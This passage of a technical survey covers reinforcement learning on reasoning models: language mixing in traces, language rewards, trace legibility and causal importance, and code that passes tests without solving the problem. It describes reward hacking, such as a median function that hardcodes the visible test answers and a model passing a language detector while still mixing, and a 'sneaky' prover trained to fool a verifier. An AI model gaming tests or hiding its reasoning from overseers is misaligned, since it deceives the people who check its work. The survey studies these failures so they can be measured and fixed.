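|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Plus SFT and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
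| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR, no language reward | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Several stages, with language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR is the critical stage for language mixing, though they call this preliminary because the reasoning models went through other training stages too. The Qwen family fits the conclusion well. SFT and human feedback reduced mixing, while the first QwQ model, also from the Qwen developers, had far more of it. Li and colleagues speculate that the developers added a language constraint before releasing the later QwQ-32B.

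R1 switched languages on more problems than R1-Zero did, but the last column shows that R1-Zero wrote twice as much of its text in the wrong language. R1-Zero switched rarely and stayed in the other language for longer when it did. DeepSeek's reward measures the share of text, and by that measure R1 was the more consistent model, which agrees with DeepSeek's own account. Checks for language mixing should report both numbers.

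Li and colleagues suspect that their decoding method hid some of R1-Zero's language mixing. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Developers should test with the sampling settings that users will get.

They then followed Tina-Open-RS1, a distilled model of 1.5 billion parameters that its developers trained further with GRPO, through that training. On English problems, the share of its responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 73% at step 800 and 100% at step 1,800. Up to step 800, mixed responses scored 0.14 to 0.26 higher than single-language ones, the same mechanism as in the eight-answer example but in a real training run. At step 1,200, single-language responses scored higher (0.611 against 0.555), but the share of mixed responses still rose to 100%. Every share in the series is a multiple of 1/64, so each may be based on as few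 as 64 responses.

### Whether mixing improves the reasoning

To test whether mixing languages caused the higher scores of mixed traces, Li and colleagues blocked all English words while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese prompts. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points on MATH-500 ($p = 0.0017$) but rose on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. They attribute the difference to the training data, where Gaokao-type questions appear mostly in Chinese, so the model reasons about them better in that language.

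Blocking words can do harm in other ways. QwQ-32B-Preview often gave its result in English even when the rest of the trace was in Chinese, and it used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division". Blocking those phrases forced it to continue with wording it had rarely used in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction itself may have lowered the score.

They also tested individual switches, some made by the model and others artificial. At about 9,600 points in the MATH-500 traces, they compared the final answer with and without a switch. In 81% of cases, the switch didn't change whether the answer was right. It turned a right answer into a wrong one in 10% and a wrong answer into a right one in 8%. On Gaokao Cloze, helpful switches outnumbered harmful ones, 14% to 10%. Both results conflict with the blocked-word experiment, in which English helped on MATH-500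 and hurt on Gaokao Cloze. Changing one word can change the rest of a long trace, so some answers may have changed for reasons that had little to do with language.

Finally, they trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activations which language switches would help, and used its predictions to block or force switches. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on Gaokao Cloze, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 over five random splits of the data. It also rose by 3.3 points on AIME 2024, which amounts to one more correct answer.

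Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, covered more languages. They tested models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Google on logic puzzles in six languages, at seven levels of difficulty, and on exam questions in 15 languages and 18 subjects. A classifier identified the language of each line of a trace, and they measured mixing by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

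where $p_k$ is the share of language $k$. Entropy is zero if every line is in the same language. But it is also zero if a model answers a Hindi question entirely in English, so it can't replace a count of text in the target language.

Mixing was most common when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. It mostly affected the reasoning, while final answers tended to stay in the user's language. It also increased with difficulty. For Qwen3-32B, entropy was 0.04 on elementary mathematics, 0.27 at high-school level and 0.35 at college level. Science subjects had more mixing than the humanities, although a line-by-line classifier may mistake some formulas for another language.

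To test the effect on accuracy, Wang and colleagues restricted which scripts models could use while reasoning. On Hindi puzzles, restricting three distilled models to Latin script improved accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to unrestricted reasoning. Accuracy on Arabic and Japanese puzzles also improved with Latin or Chinese script, and the prompt's own script gave the worst results. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, restricting models to the native script gave about the same accuracy as no restriction.

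These results favour reasoning in a language the model knows well, but not mixing languages. Models allowed both Latin and Chinese script did not beat models allowed only one, as they should have if mixing were useful in itself. Chinese puzzles also showed no clear loss under a Chinese-only rule, unlike MATH-500 in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so mixing may help with some mathematics but not with logic. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work on logic puzzles in which answers without mixing were more accurate.

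### The case for harmless drift

Language mixing could spread during training even if it doesn't help the model reach correct answers. A pretrained model has seen both languages and sometimes switches between them. SFT and human feedback normally suppress this, as in the Qwen2.5 figures, but R1-Zero skipped both, so its mixing could drift like any other trait that training neither rewards nor penalizes.

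Several results fit this account. Most individual language switches changed nothing. In DeepSeek's ablation, suppressing the mixing left math performance about the same, though it should have fallen if the mixing were useful. Kirouane and Petrocheilos cite a similar case in a small model, where rewarding only accuracy drove language consistency to zero, and adding a language term to the reward restored it without reducing accuracy. In Tina, mixing kept increasing after its measured advantage had disappeared.

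These results don't rule out a benefit from mixing languages. QwQ-32B-Preview solved about nine in ten MATH-500 problems, so most single changes had little chance to affect the result, and several small benefits in one trace could still add up. The increase in mixing is also hard to explain by chance alone. Under random drift, mixing that began in a tenth of a model's traces should disappear more often than it spreads. Yet language consistency fell in DeepSeek's 7B run, mixing took over in Tina, and Magistral's and MiMo's developers ran into the same problem. Developers are more likely to write about mixing when they see it, which weakens this argument but doesn't refute it.

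If length improves accuracy, mixed-language traces could also score better simply because they are longer. Reinforcement learning tends to lengthen reasoning, and a longer trace has more chances to contain a language switch. Li and colleagues also found slightly more switches per token in longer traces.

A developer could tell these explanations apart by repeating a short training run with several random seeds and comparing mixed-language and single-language answers of similar length. Drift should vary in direction from run to run, while a real benefit should move most runs the same way and remain after controlling for length.

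### Rewards that other developers have used

Mistral wanted its Magistral models to reason in the user's language. *Magistral* (2025) reports that in early experiments without a language constraint, the outputs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. To fix this, Mistral translated 10% of its English training problems into six other languages. It then removed formulas and code from the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and ran a language classifier on each. If all three were in the same language, the model received a bonus of 0.1. Mistral reports that the outputs then mixed languages very little, that performance was maintained, and that the model could also reason in languages outside the translated set.

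Other methods penalize mixed languages. *SRPO* (2025), a training method for mathematics and code, subtracts 0.1 for any mixing. *FEVO* (2025), which trains models for finance, subtracts 0.5 if neither Chinese nor English makes up a large enough share of the response, so a response entirely in the wrong one of the two avoids the penalty. *R3S* (2026) makes language a condition of the reward instead of adding a separate term. A correct answer earns 1 only if the trace and the answer are both in the target language and pass checks for format and repetition. A wrong answer that meets the same conditions earns 0.1, and everything else earns 0.

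These rewards are hard to compare directly because each scheme gives a right answer a different value. Dividing the language term by that value gives the largest accuracy advantage from mixing languages that the term can outweigh, if the detector catches the mixing.

| Reward | Language term | Value of a right answer over a wrong one | Accuracy lead it can outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Share of target-language words | 1 | 20 points at a consistency of 0.8; 4 points at 0.96 |
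| *SRPO* | −0.1 | 1 | 10 points |
| *Magistral* | +0.1 | 0.9 | 11 points |
| *FEVO* | −0.5 | 3.5 | 14 points |
| *R3S* | Gate | 0.9 if the checks pass, otherwise 0 | Any lead |

All three fixed terms would outweigh a lead of 5.6 points, the largest benefit that Li and colleagues measured, but none would reverse the 25-point lead in the eight-answer example. DeepSeek's reward might not outweigh even the 5.6-point lead, because the traces of QwQ-32B-Preview were about 4% non-Chinese and would lose only about 0.04.

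A gate that gives mixed-language responses zero reward is the surest way to stop mixing, but it may also have the most serious drawbacks. It rewards a correct mixed-language answer less than a wrong answer in the right language. If every sample in a group mixes languages, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that rarely reasons in the target language therefore needs supervised fine-tuning first.

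### Formulas, code and names

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, also saw language mixing when it applied reinforcement learning to its pretrained MiMo-7B, and tried a penalty to reduce it. *MiMo* (2025) reports that Chinese characters in an English response were easy to detect, but English in a Chinese response was not, because equations and code contain English words. The penalty did not fully stop the mixing, and it risked making the model answer every question in English.

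Suppose a Chinese solution has 200 Chinese words and 50 items such as "sin", "return" and variable names. A simple word count gives it a consistency of 0.8. The same solution in English scores 1, because "sin" and "return" count as English. The model can therefore gain 0.2 on such problems by switching from Chinese to English, and a program that measures consistency against the language of the response, not the question, will give the English solution a perfect score.

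Xiaomi's final reward measured only accuracy. The company addressed language mixing by removing mixed-language samples from its SFT data, and the main MiMo-7B-RL model started from the SFT version.

Removing formulas and code before counting, as Mistral does, fixes much of the problem but leaves some judgement calls. The program that Li and colleagues used ignores single letters, common function names and groups of two or three capitals, which usually label points in geometry. It would also ignore "LCM", the English abbreviation for least common multiple. But it counts "Cauchy" in a Chinese sentence about a Cauchy equation, although many Chinese mathematicians would write the name that way. A reward that used this rule would discourage ordinary technical writing. Developers can find such errors by comparing the program's marks with those of bilingual readers on a sample of traces.

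A different weakness of checks on a whole response is that a model can learn to pass them while still mixing languages. *Think Natively* (2025) trained a model called M-Thinker with a penalty of 1 unless a detector found only the user's language in both the reasoning and the answer. A second reward came from an AI judge that compared the reasoning with the model's own reasoning in English. According to *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), M-Thinker often wrote poor reasoning full of Chinese and English words, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector. A similar whole-response check worked well in a baseline without the judge's reward, so a coarse detector may be good enough unless getting past it raises another part of the reward.

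The program that checks answers can also introduce a bias toward one language. In Greek notation, 17.500 means 17,500, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that one of their own scorers had misread such numbers. In training, this mistake would mark correct Greek answers wrong and make English answers look more accurate by comparison.

### What the user's language costs

Prompting is the quickest way to change the language of a trace, but it can reduce accuracy. *LANG* (2026) reports that a prompting method raised the language consistency of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 23.3% to 85.1% on a multilingual mathematics test, while accuracy dropped by 11.3%. Training without a language constraint raised accuracy and lowered consistency.

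The gap may be smaller for a large model in widely spoken languages. Mistral translated AIME 2024 into six languages and averaged Magistral Medium's results over 64 runs in each. The model reasoned and answered in the language of the question.

| Language | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| English | 73.6% |
| Spanish | 69.3% |
| French | 68.5% |
| German | 66.8% |
| Italian | 66.7% |
| Russian | 65.0% |
| Chinese | 63.7% |

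Scores in the other languages are 4.3 to 9.9 points lower than in English. Mistral says the language constraint may be responsible, but it found a roughly similar gap in the model before reasoning training, so the constraint may have lowered scores only a little. To measure its effect, Mistral would have to test a version trained without the bonus on the same translated questions.

Newer methods try to make the model better at reasoning in the target language, so that switching to another language helps it less. LANG gives the model hints in the user's language during reinforcement learning, along with a language reward, and reports near-perfect language consistency without the usual loss of accuracy. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning on a mix of plentiful English reasoning traces, some traces in other languages, and ordinary multilingual examples without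 reasoning. The ordinary examples are much easier to collect, and they are meant to teach the model to follow the language of the prompt even in languages for which it has seen no traces.

A developer can also apply the language reward only to the answer, not to the reasoning trace. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes a medical system, CURE-Med, that checks the language of the final answer in 13 languages, including Swahili. The model then doesn't have to reason in a language it handles less well, and this is enough for people who read only the answer. But a Swahili-speaking doctor who wants to check the diagnosis may find the reasoning in English.

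## Measuring and restoring reasoning that others can follow

A trace written in one language can still be of little use to a reader. Suppose a shop sells 12 boxes of 8 pens and customers return 5 pens. One model writes "12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 5 = 91". Another writes "multiply the boxes by the pens in each, then take off the returns", and answers 91. The second trace is easy to read, but a reader can't work out 91 from it without the numbers in the question. Either model might also have answered 91 without writing a trace.

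These are separate properties, and each needs its own test.

| Property | Question | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Can a reader follow and check the trace? | Ask people or weaker models to tell right solutions from wrong ones |
| Sufficiency | Does the trace contain enough to reach the answer? | Give another model the trace without the question |
| Causal importance | Did the model's answer depend on the trace? | Cut the trace short and see whether the answer changes |

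The most important property depends on the reader's purpose. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists three tasks for overseers: auditing a system before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A user who only wants to check a sum needs a legible trace, whether or not the model relied on it. An investigator who wants to know why a model did something also needs the trace to be causally important, because a clear account that played no part in the decision doesn't explain it.

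### Human checking after correctness-only training

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, an early experiment, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested legibility on human readers. They took a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text that included derivations written by people, and trained it on grade-school maths problems with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Accuracy rose a great deal. The solutions grew longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

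The researchers recruited 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. The solutions, half of them correct, came from the starting model and from the trained model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. The contractors were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that errors nearly doubled. Accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

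The before-and-after comparison links the change to the training, but the time limit makes the size of the effect harder to interpret. A reader with 45 seconds may be unable to follow a solution that works through a problem three times, while a reader with five minutes may follow it easily. Both would struggle with the unintelligible solutions from late in training.

### A small model as a stand-in for the reader

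Kirchner and colleagues trained a second, much smaller model to predict whether a solution was correct, so that they could put a reader's judgement into the reward without paying people to read every solution. They called the small model the verifier and the large one the prover. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

Rewarding the prover for high scores from the verifier would also encourage wrong solutions that look right. The researchers therefore trained the prover in two roles: a "helpful" one, rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and a "sneaky" one, rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly. After each round, they trained a new verifier on data that included the latest solutions from both roles, so mistakes that one verifier missed became training examples for the next.

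The exact reward is surprising. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for that problem and role. In the helpful role, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer is right} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A wrong solution that scores 0.6 above average gets −0.6, while a right solution that scores below average gets −1. Under this reward, being convincing matters more than being right. The researchers tried a version that put correctness first, and it trained worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics.

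With the first version, the helpful prover became more accurate over successive rounds, and the judges became faster and more accurate at checking its solutions. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's. But according to OpenAI, the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

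The results depended on the verifier's size. They were similar for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but at a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions ended up accurate but hard to read. The researchers had not tuned the settings for every size, so these limits may not be firm.

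The accuracy lost by training for legibility may be smaller than it looks. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. They also suggest letting one model reason without having to be legible and training another to turn the result into a clear proof. That could restore legibility with little loss of accuracy, which would suit a user who only wants to check the answer but not an investigator who needs to see the first model's own reasoning.

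The method also needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tried it on only one fairly easy dataset.

### Measuring sufficiency and causal importance

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the other two properties into numbers. To measure causal importance, they cut a trace after its first $k$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives to its original answer. They compare this with $p_T$, the probability after the full trace of $T$ tokens, and average over all the cuts:

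$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the original answer and anything else. With base-2 logarithms, JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Suppose a model ends up 90% sure of its answer. If it was already 90% sure before it began to reason, every term is zero and so is the score. If it was 10% sure for the first half of the trace and 90% sure for the second, each term in the first half is 0.53 and the score is 0.27.

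Because the score is an average, it can be low even when the answer depended on part of the trace. If the model works out the answer in the first tenth of the trace and spends the rest checking it, the score is only 0.05. A developer should therefore look at the individual values of $p_k$ before concluding that the trace had no effect on the answer.

To measure sufficiency, the researchers delete the answer from the trace wherever it appears word for word. They then ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer from what remains, once with the original question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two replies match and 0 otherwise. Using GPT-4.1-mini instead gave nearly the same results, with a correlation of 0.97.

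This test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing if the other model can fill them in. The instructions also allow the reply "no answer found", and the formula as written would count two such replies as a match. It would be better to score that case as a failure when reusing the measure.

### What happened on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues chose 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can generate and grade. The tasks include geometry, ciphers, small sudokus and operations on grids of numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on each task using GRPO and a reward for correct answers. Beforehand, the model could follow instructions but had no reasoning training.

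Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 tasks ended with a score below 0.1. Sufficiency fell on 17. On each measure, more than half of the tasks did not get worse, so the result is better described as unreliable than as a general decline.

The traces show how the written reasoning changes when a score falls. On a geometry task, where both scores rose, training led the model to write out slopes, line equations and the point where two lines cross. On a task that requires a series of changes to a matrix, accuracy improved, but the traces shrank to a rough plan that left out the intermediate matrices. In the same experiment with Llama 3.2-3B, the trace for one puzzle became the phrase "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt's description of the format.

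Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Among tasks with smaller gains, sufficiency fell on 63%. That figure matches 17 out of 27, so every fall in sufficiency was probably in this group. But both measures also improved on the hardest level of the MATH dataset, where accuracy rose by only 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

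Yu and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to learn many of these tasks without written reasoning. To test this, they repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned scored 5 points lower on average than the one that didn't. On the other tasks it scored 18 points higher. This control is easy to repeat. If a model does as well without a trace, the reward does nothing to keep the trace useful, and its quality can drift like anything else that goes unrewarded.

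Tasks with high scores before training also tended to have high scores afterwards, with rank correlations of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. Model size may also matter. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with low scores on most tasks, while the 7-billion-parameter model had more tasks where its traces were clearer after training.

### Two repairs

The first repair is a small dose of SFT before reinforcement learning, much like DeepSeek's cold start. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to solve examples step by step as if teaching a student, and trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. Then they ran the same reinforcement learning as before. These are the approximate averages at the end:

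| SFT examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 | 30% |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 | About 50% or more |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 | Up to 63% |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 | Up to 63% |

Both measures fell during reinforcement learning without SFT, but the same outcome-only reward raised them when SFT came first. Once the model could solve the tasks by writing out steps, doing so became a way to earn the reward. The rise in accuracy suggests that the examples taught the model new methods as well as clearer writing. This repair also requires a stronger model that can already do the task.

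The second repair adds one of the measures to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \alpha \times \text{sufficiency} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = R_{\text{answer}} + \beta \times \text{causal importance}$$

To save compute, the researchers estimated causal importance by cutting the reasoning at ten points instead of at every token. Adding either measure to the reward generally raised the other as well, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the plain reward. A weight of 1 worked best for both measures.

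With $\alpha = 1$, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace receives the same reward as a right answer with an insufficient one. Like the language-consistency reward, this weight could push a model toward clear but wrong solutions if vague ones were right more often. That evidently didn't happen here, but a developer using this weight on other tasks should watch accuracy closely.

A model could also raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace. Yu and colleagues checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question as well as the answer, and the improvement remained. A separate check with an AI judge found more concrete steps and more explicit calculations, though less varied vocabulary.

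The reward for causal importance has a weakness that the paper does not test. The score is higher when the model becomes sure of its answer late, so a model could raise its score by delaying the decisive step. A trace that finds the answer quickly and then checks it would score lower, although many readers would prefer it.

The effect on accuracy is better established for the causal-importance reward than for the sufficiency reward. In three additional runs with the causal-importance reward, final accuracy again stayed close to the baseline, although the baseline learned faster at first. The sufficiency reward needs two calls to an outside model for every sample, which was expensive enough that the researchers halved the number of samples per question and skipped the repeat runs. Neither reward reliably improved accuracy on tasks where the model started near zero, because a bonus for clear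 steps provides no information about which steps to take.

### Can a weaker model finish the work?

Kirchner and colleagues asked their small model to judge complete solutions. Another way to test legibility is to give a weaker model part of a trace and see whether it can finish the problem. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito did this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), with 12 open models and 7,033 problems in competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic, or 84,396 traces in total.

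The test uses reasoning traces that led to the right answer. After every third sentence of a trace, two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, receive everything up to that point, continue the reasoning and answer. The main score, transfer utility, is their average accuracy over the whole length of the trace. A second score measures how evenly the help is spread, because a trace that gave away the answer in its first sentence would have very high transfer utility.

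| Model | Accuracy | Rank, transfer utility | Rank, shortness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
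| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to −0.36. They conclude that current training produces traces that work for strong models but are opaque to weaker ones. GPT-OSS-120B fits this description, ranking first for accuracy but 11th for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking is an exception, ranking joint third for accuracy and first for transfer utility.

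The overall ranks in the table give a much weaker correlation, about −0.17. Without the two GPT-OSS models, it becomes about +0.3. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, and the published interval is too narrow to reflect the uncertainty of a sample of only 12. The safer conclusion is that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a trace that a weaker model can use.

Longer traces tended to help the small models more, with a correlation of 0.68. This is a problem for developers who want reasoning to use less compute, because the shortest traces often leave out steps that a weaker reader needs. But length explains only part of the result, since the ranking adjusted for length still had a correlation of 0.73 with the original. The ranking also changed little with other small models, or without the parts of traces that came after the answer first appeared.

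They also asked small models to judge whether whole traces were right or wrong. On maths problems, traces from models that had ranked high for transfer utility were easier to check. When a small model flagged one of these traces as wrong, the trace was more likely to actually be wrong. On science questions this relationship disappeared after they adjusted for length, probably because checking the science takes facts that the small models don't know, however clear the steps are.

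None of this shows that outcome-only rewards made the low-ranking traces hard to use. The 12 models differ in size, pretraining data, SFT examples and pressure to be brief, and the ranking doesn't include a version of any of them from before reinforcement learning. One pair even shows the opposite pattern. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained by SFT alone, ranks 10th, while DeepSeek-R1, which went through two stages of reinforcement learning, ranks 3rd. Testing the cause would require measuring transfer utility at several points in a single training run. Nobody has tested the ranking on human readers either.

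Developers can't expect an existing reward model to measure transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues scored the traces with three of them, including one that grades each step, and found that the scores had almost no relationship with transfer utility once they compared only correct traces.

### Right answers with invalid traces

Developers often keep only the traces that end in a correct answer as SFT examples. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues showed in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026) how much invalid reasoning this filter can miss. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems whose structure is fully known, so a program could check every step of a trace as well as the answer.

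In one problem, the number of organs in a manatee is the number of its salivary glands plus the number of its ilea (parts of the intestine). Each manatee has 21 salivary glands, and the salt marsh also happens to have 21 manatees. A trace that adds the number of manatees to the number of ilea therefore gets the right total from the wrong quantity. Because the arithmetic is correct, a reader can find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

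The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and their traces were all valid, with no unnecessary steps. The share of the model's correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no errors in form or arithmetic, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted them.

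This was supervised training on example traces, so we can't infer the effects of reinforcement learning from it. But it does show that traces can become unreliable on harder problems even when every example is sound and no reward favours a shortcut. Developers who build a cold-start set from a model's own correct answers should therefore check a sample of the steps, especially on the hardest problems.

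Puduppully and colleagues then damaged the training traces on purpose. In some runs they shuffled all the tokens in the opening sentences into a random order. In others they paired each problem with a trace from a different problem. The models learned to write the same kind of damaged trace, and none of their traces passed the checker. This is how often they still got the answer right:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
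|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From a different problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

How well a trace reads is a poor guide to whether it helps. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model got three times as many of the 15-operation problems right as a model with no trace, even though part of each trace was gibberish. The traces from other problems look more normal because every sentence is well formed, but a model that wrote them did slightly worse than one that wrote nothing.

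### The dispute over strange wording

Some production models write reasoning traces in very odd English. OpenAI's o3 has produced strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and in some of its traces the word "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as in ordinary web text. People who study these traces disagree about whether such wording helps the model reason.

One argument is that the problem lies with the reader, because a trace is a set of working notes. Nobody expects a stranger to understand notes someone typed in a hurry on a phone. Many developers also penalise long traces, which encourages shorthand. If the odd wording is shorthand, training the model to write for outsiders may make it less accurate. The shuffled traces support part of this argument, since they show that text no person could follow can still help a model reach the answer. The rankings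 do too, if the strongest models leave out steps because they don't need them.

Much of the shorthand also looks human. DeepSeek-V3.2 starts a long trace in fairly complete sentences and later drops verbs and the spaces after commas, as a person taking notes might. One model's trace contained a Chinese phrase with a wrong character that sounds like the right one, which is a common mistake when people type Chinese phonetically. The model probably learned this mistake from people's informal writing. A patient reader can learn to follow this kind of shorthand.

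Some of the odd wording, however, seems to have no use. DeepSeek-V3.2's shorthand often doesn't save tokens. In a puzzle about events named after animals, the model abbreviated "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", turning each one-token word into two tokens. A later passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and would have taken 89 with the words written out. The model seems to have copied the look of human notes without the saving that leads people to abbreviate. It is also hard to see what o3 could gain by writing the same word twice in a row, and drift explains such wording more easily.

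The cause in o3 is less clear than these examples suggest. Its most extreme repetition seems to have appeared during the safety training that followed the main reinforcement learning. Before that stage, o3 repeated itself less but already used some words in unusual senses. This may be worse for readers than obvious gibberish, because they may not notice that a familiar word has a new meaning.

Most other companies' models write their reasoning traces in more ordinary English than o3 does. Some people take this as a sign that strange wording is an avoidable accident of one company's training. Others reply that those companies may have trained their models to write readable traces, either directly or by starting from an earlier model's traces. Outsiders seldom know enough about the training to tell which explanation is right.

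A developer can test whether a model's odd wording helps it reach correct answers by having the model continue from three versions of its traces: the original, one with the odd passages deleted, and one with those passages rewritten in plain English. If accuracy is the same in all three, the wording is probably useless and training can discourage it with little loss of accuracy. If deleting the passages lowers accuracy but rewriting them doesn't, their content matters but the odd wording doesn't, and SFT on the rewritten traces is a reasonable fix.

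If only the original trace works, the result is harder to interpret. The odd wording may carry information that the rewrite lost, or the model may do worse when continuing from text unlike its own, as may have happened when Li and colleagues blocked English words in Chinese traces. A short round of SFT on the rewritten traces, followed by the same test, would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy recovers after this training, the odd wording wasn't necessary for it.

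## Catching code that passes its tests without solving the problem

Code is easier to grade than a reasoning trace because a developer can run it. Most grading uses unit tests, each of which calls the code with a fixed input and compares the result with an expected value. In RLVR, the reward is either the fraction of tests that pass, or 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

Tests cover only a finite number of inputs, so a program can be overfit, meaning that it passes every test but is wrong on other inputs, like the faulty arithmetic-progression function in the earlier example.

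### A median function with three tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. That is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The model can see three tests, which expect 2 for the list [3, 1, 2], 5 for [5] and 8 for [7, 9, 8]. A general solution passes them, and so does this program:

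```python
def median(xs):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): 2, (5,): 5, (7, 9, 8): 8}
    return answers.get(tuple(xs), 0)
```

It looks up the three expected values and returns 0 for any other list. A third program sorts the list properly but forgets about even lengths:

```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
```

All three programs earn the full reward, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. Ten tests held out from training distinguish them. Six use odd-length lists, and four use even-length lists whose two middle values differ. None of the lists has a median of 0.

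| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General solution | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Forgets even lengths | 100% | 60% | 40 points |
| Looks up three answers | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The last column is the quantity to track during training:

$$\text{gap} = \text{visible pass rate} - \text{held-out pass rate}$$

Suppose that during training the average pass rate rises from 40% to 90% on visible tests and from 35% to 60% on held-out tests. The gap has grown from 5 points to 30, and only half of the apparent improvement carries over to new inputs. The starting gap matters because held-out tests may be harder than visible ones.

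*SpecBench* (2026) measured the gap between coding agents' scores on visible and held-out tests in long tasks. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the held-out tests, and even the strongest had some gap. Visible scores can therefore hide most of the difference between a good coding model and a poor one, though these results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

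### Telling the causes apart

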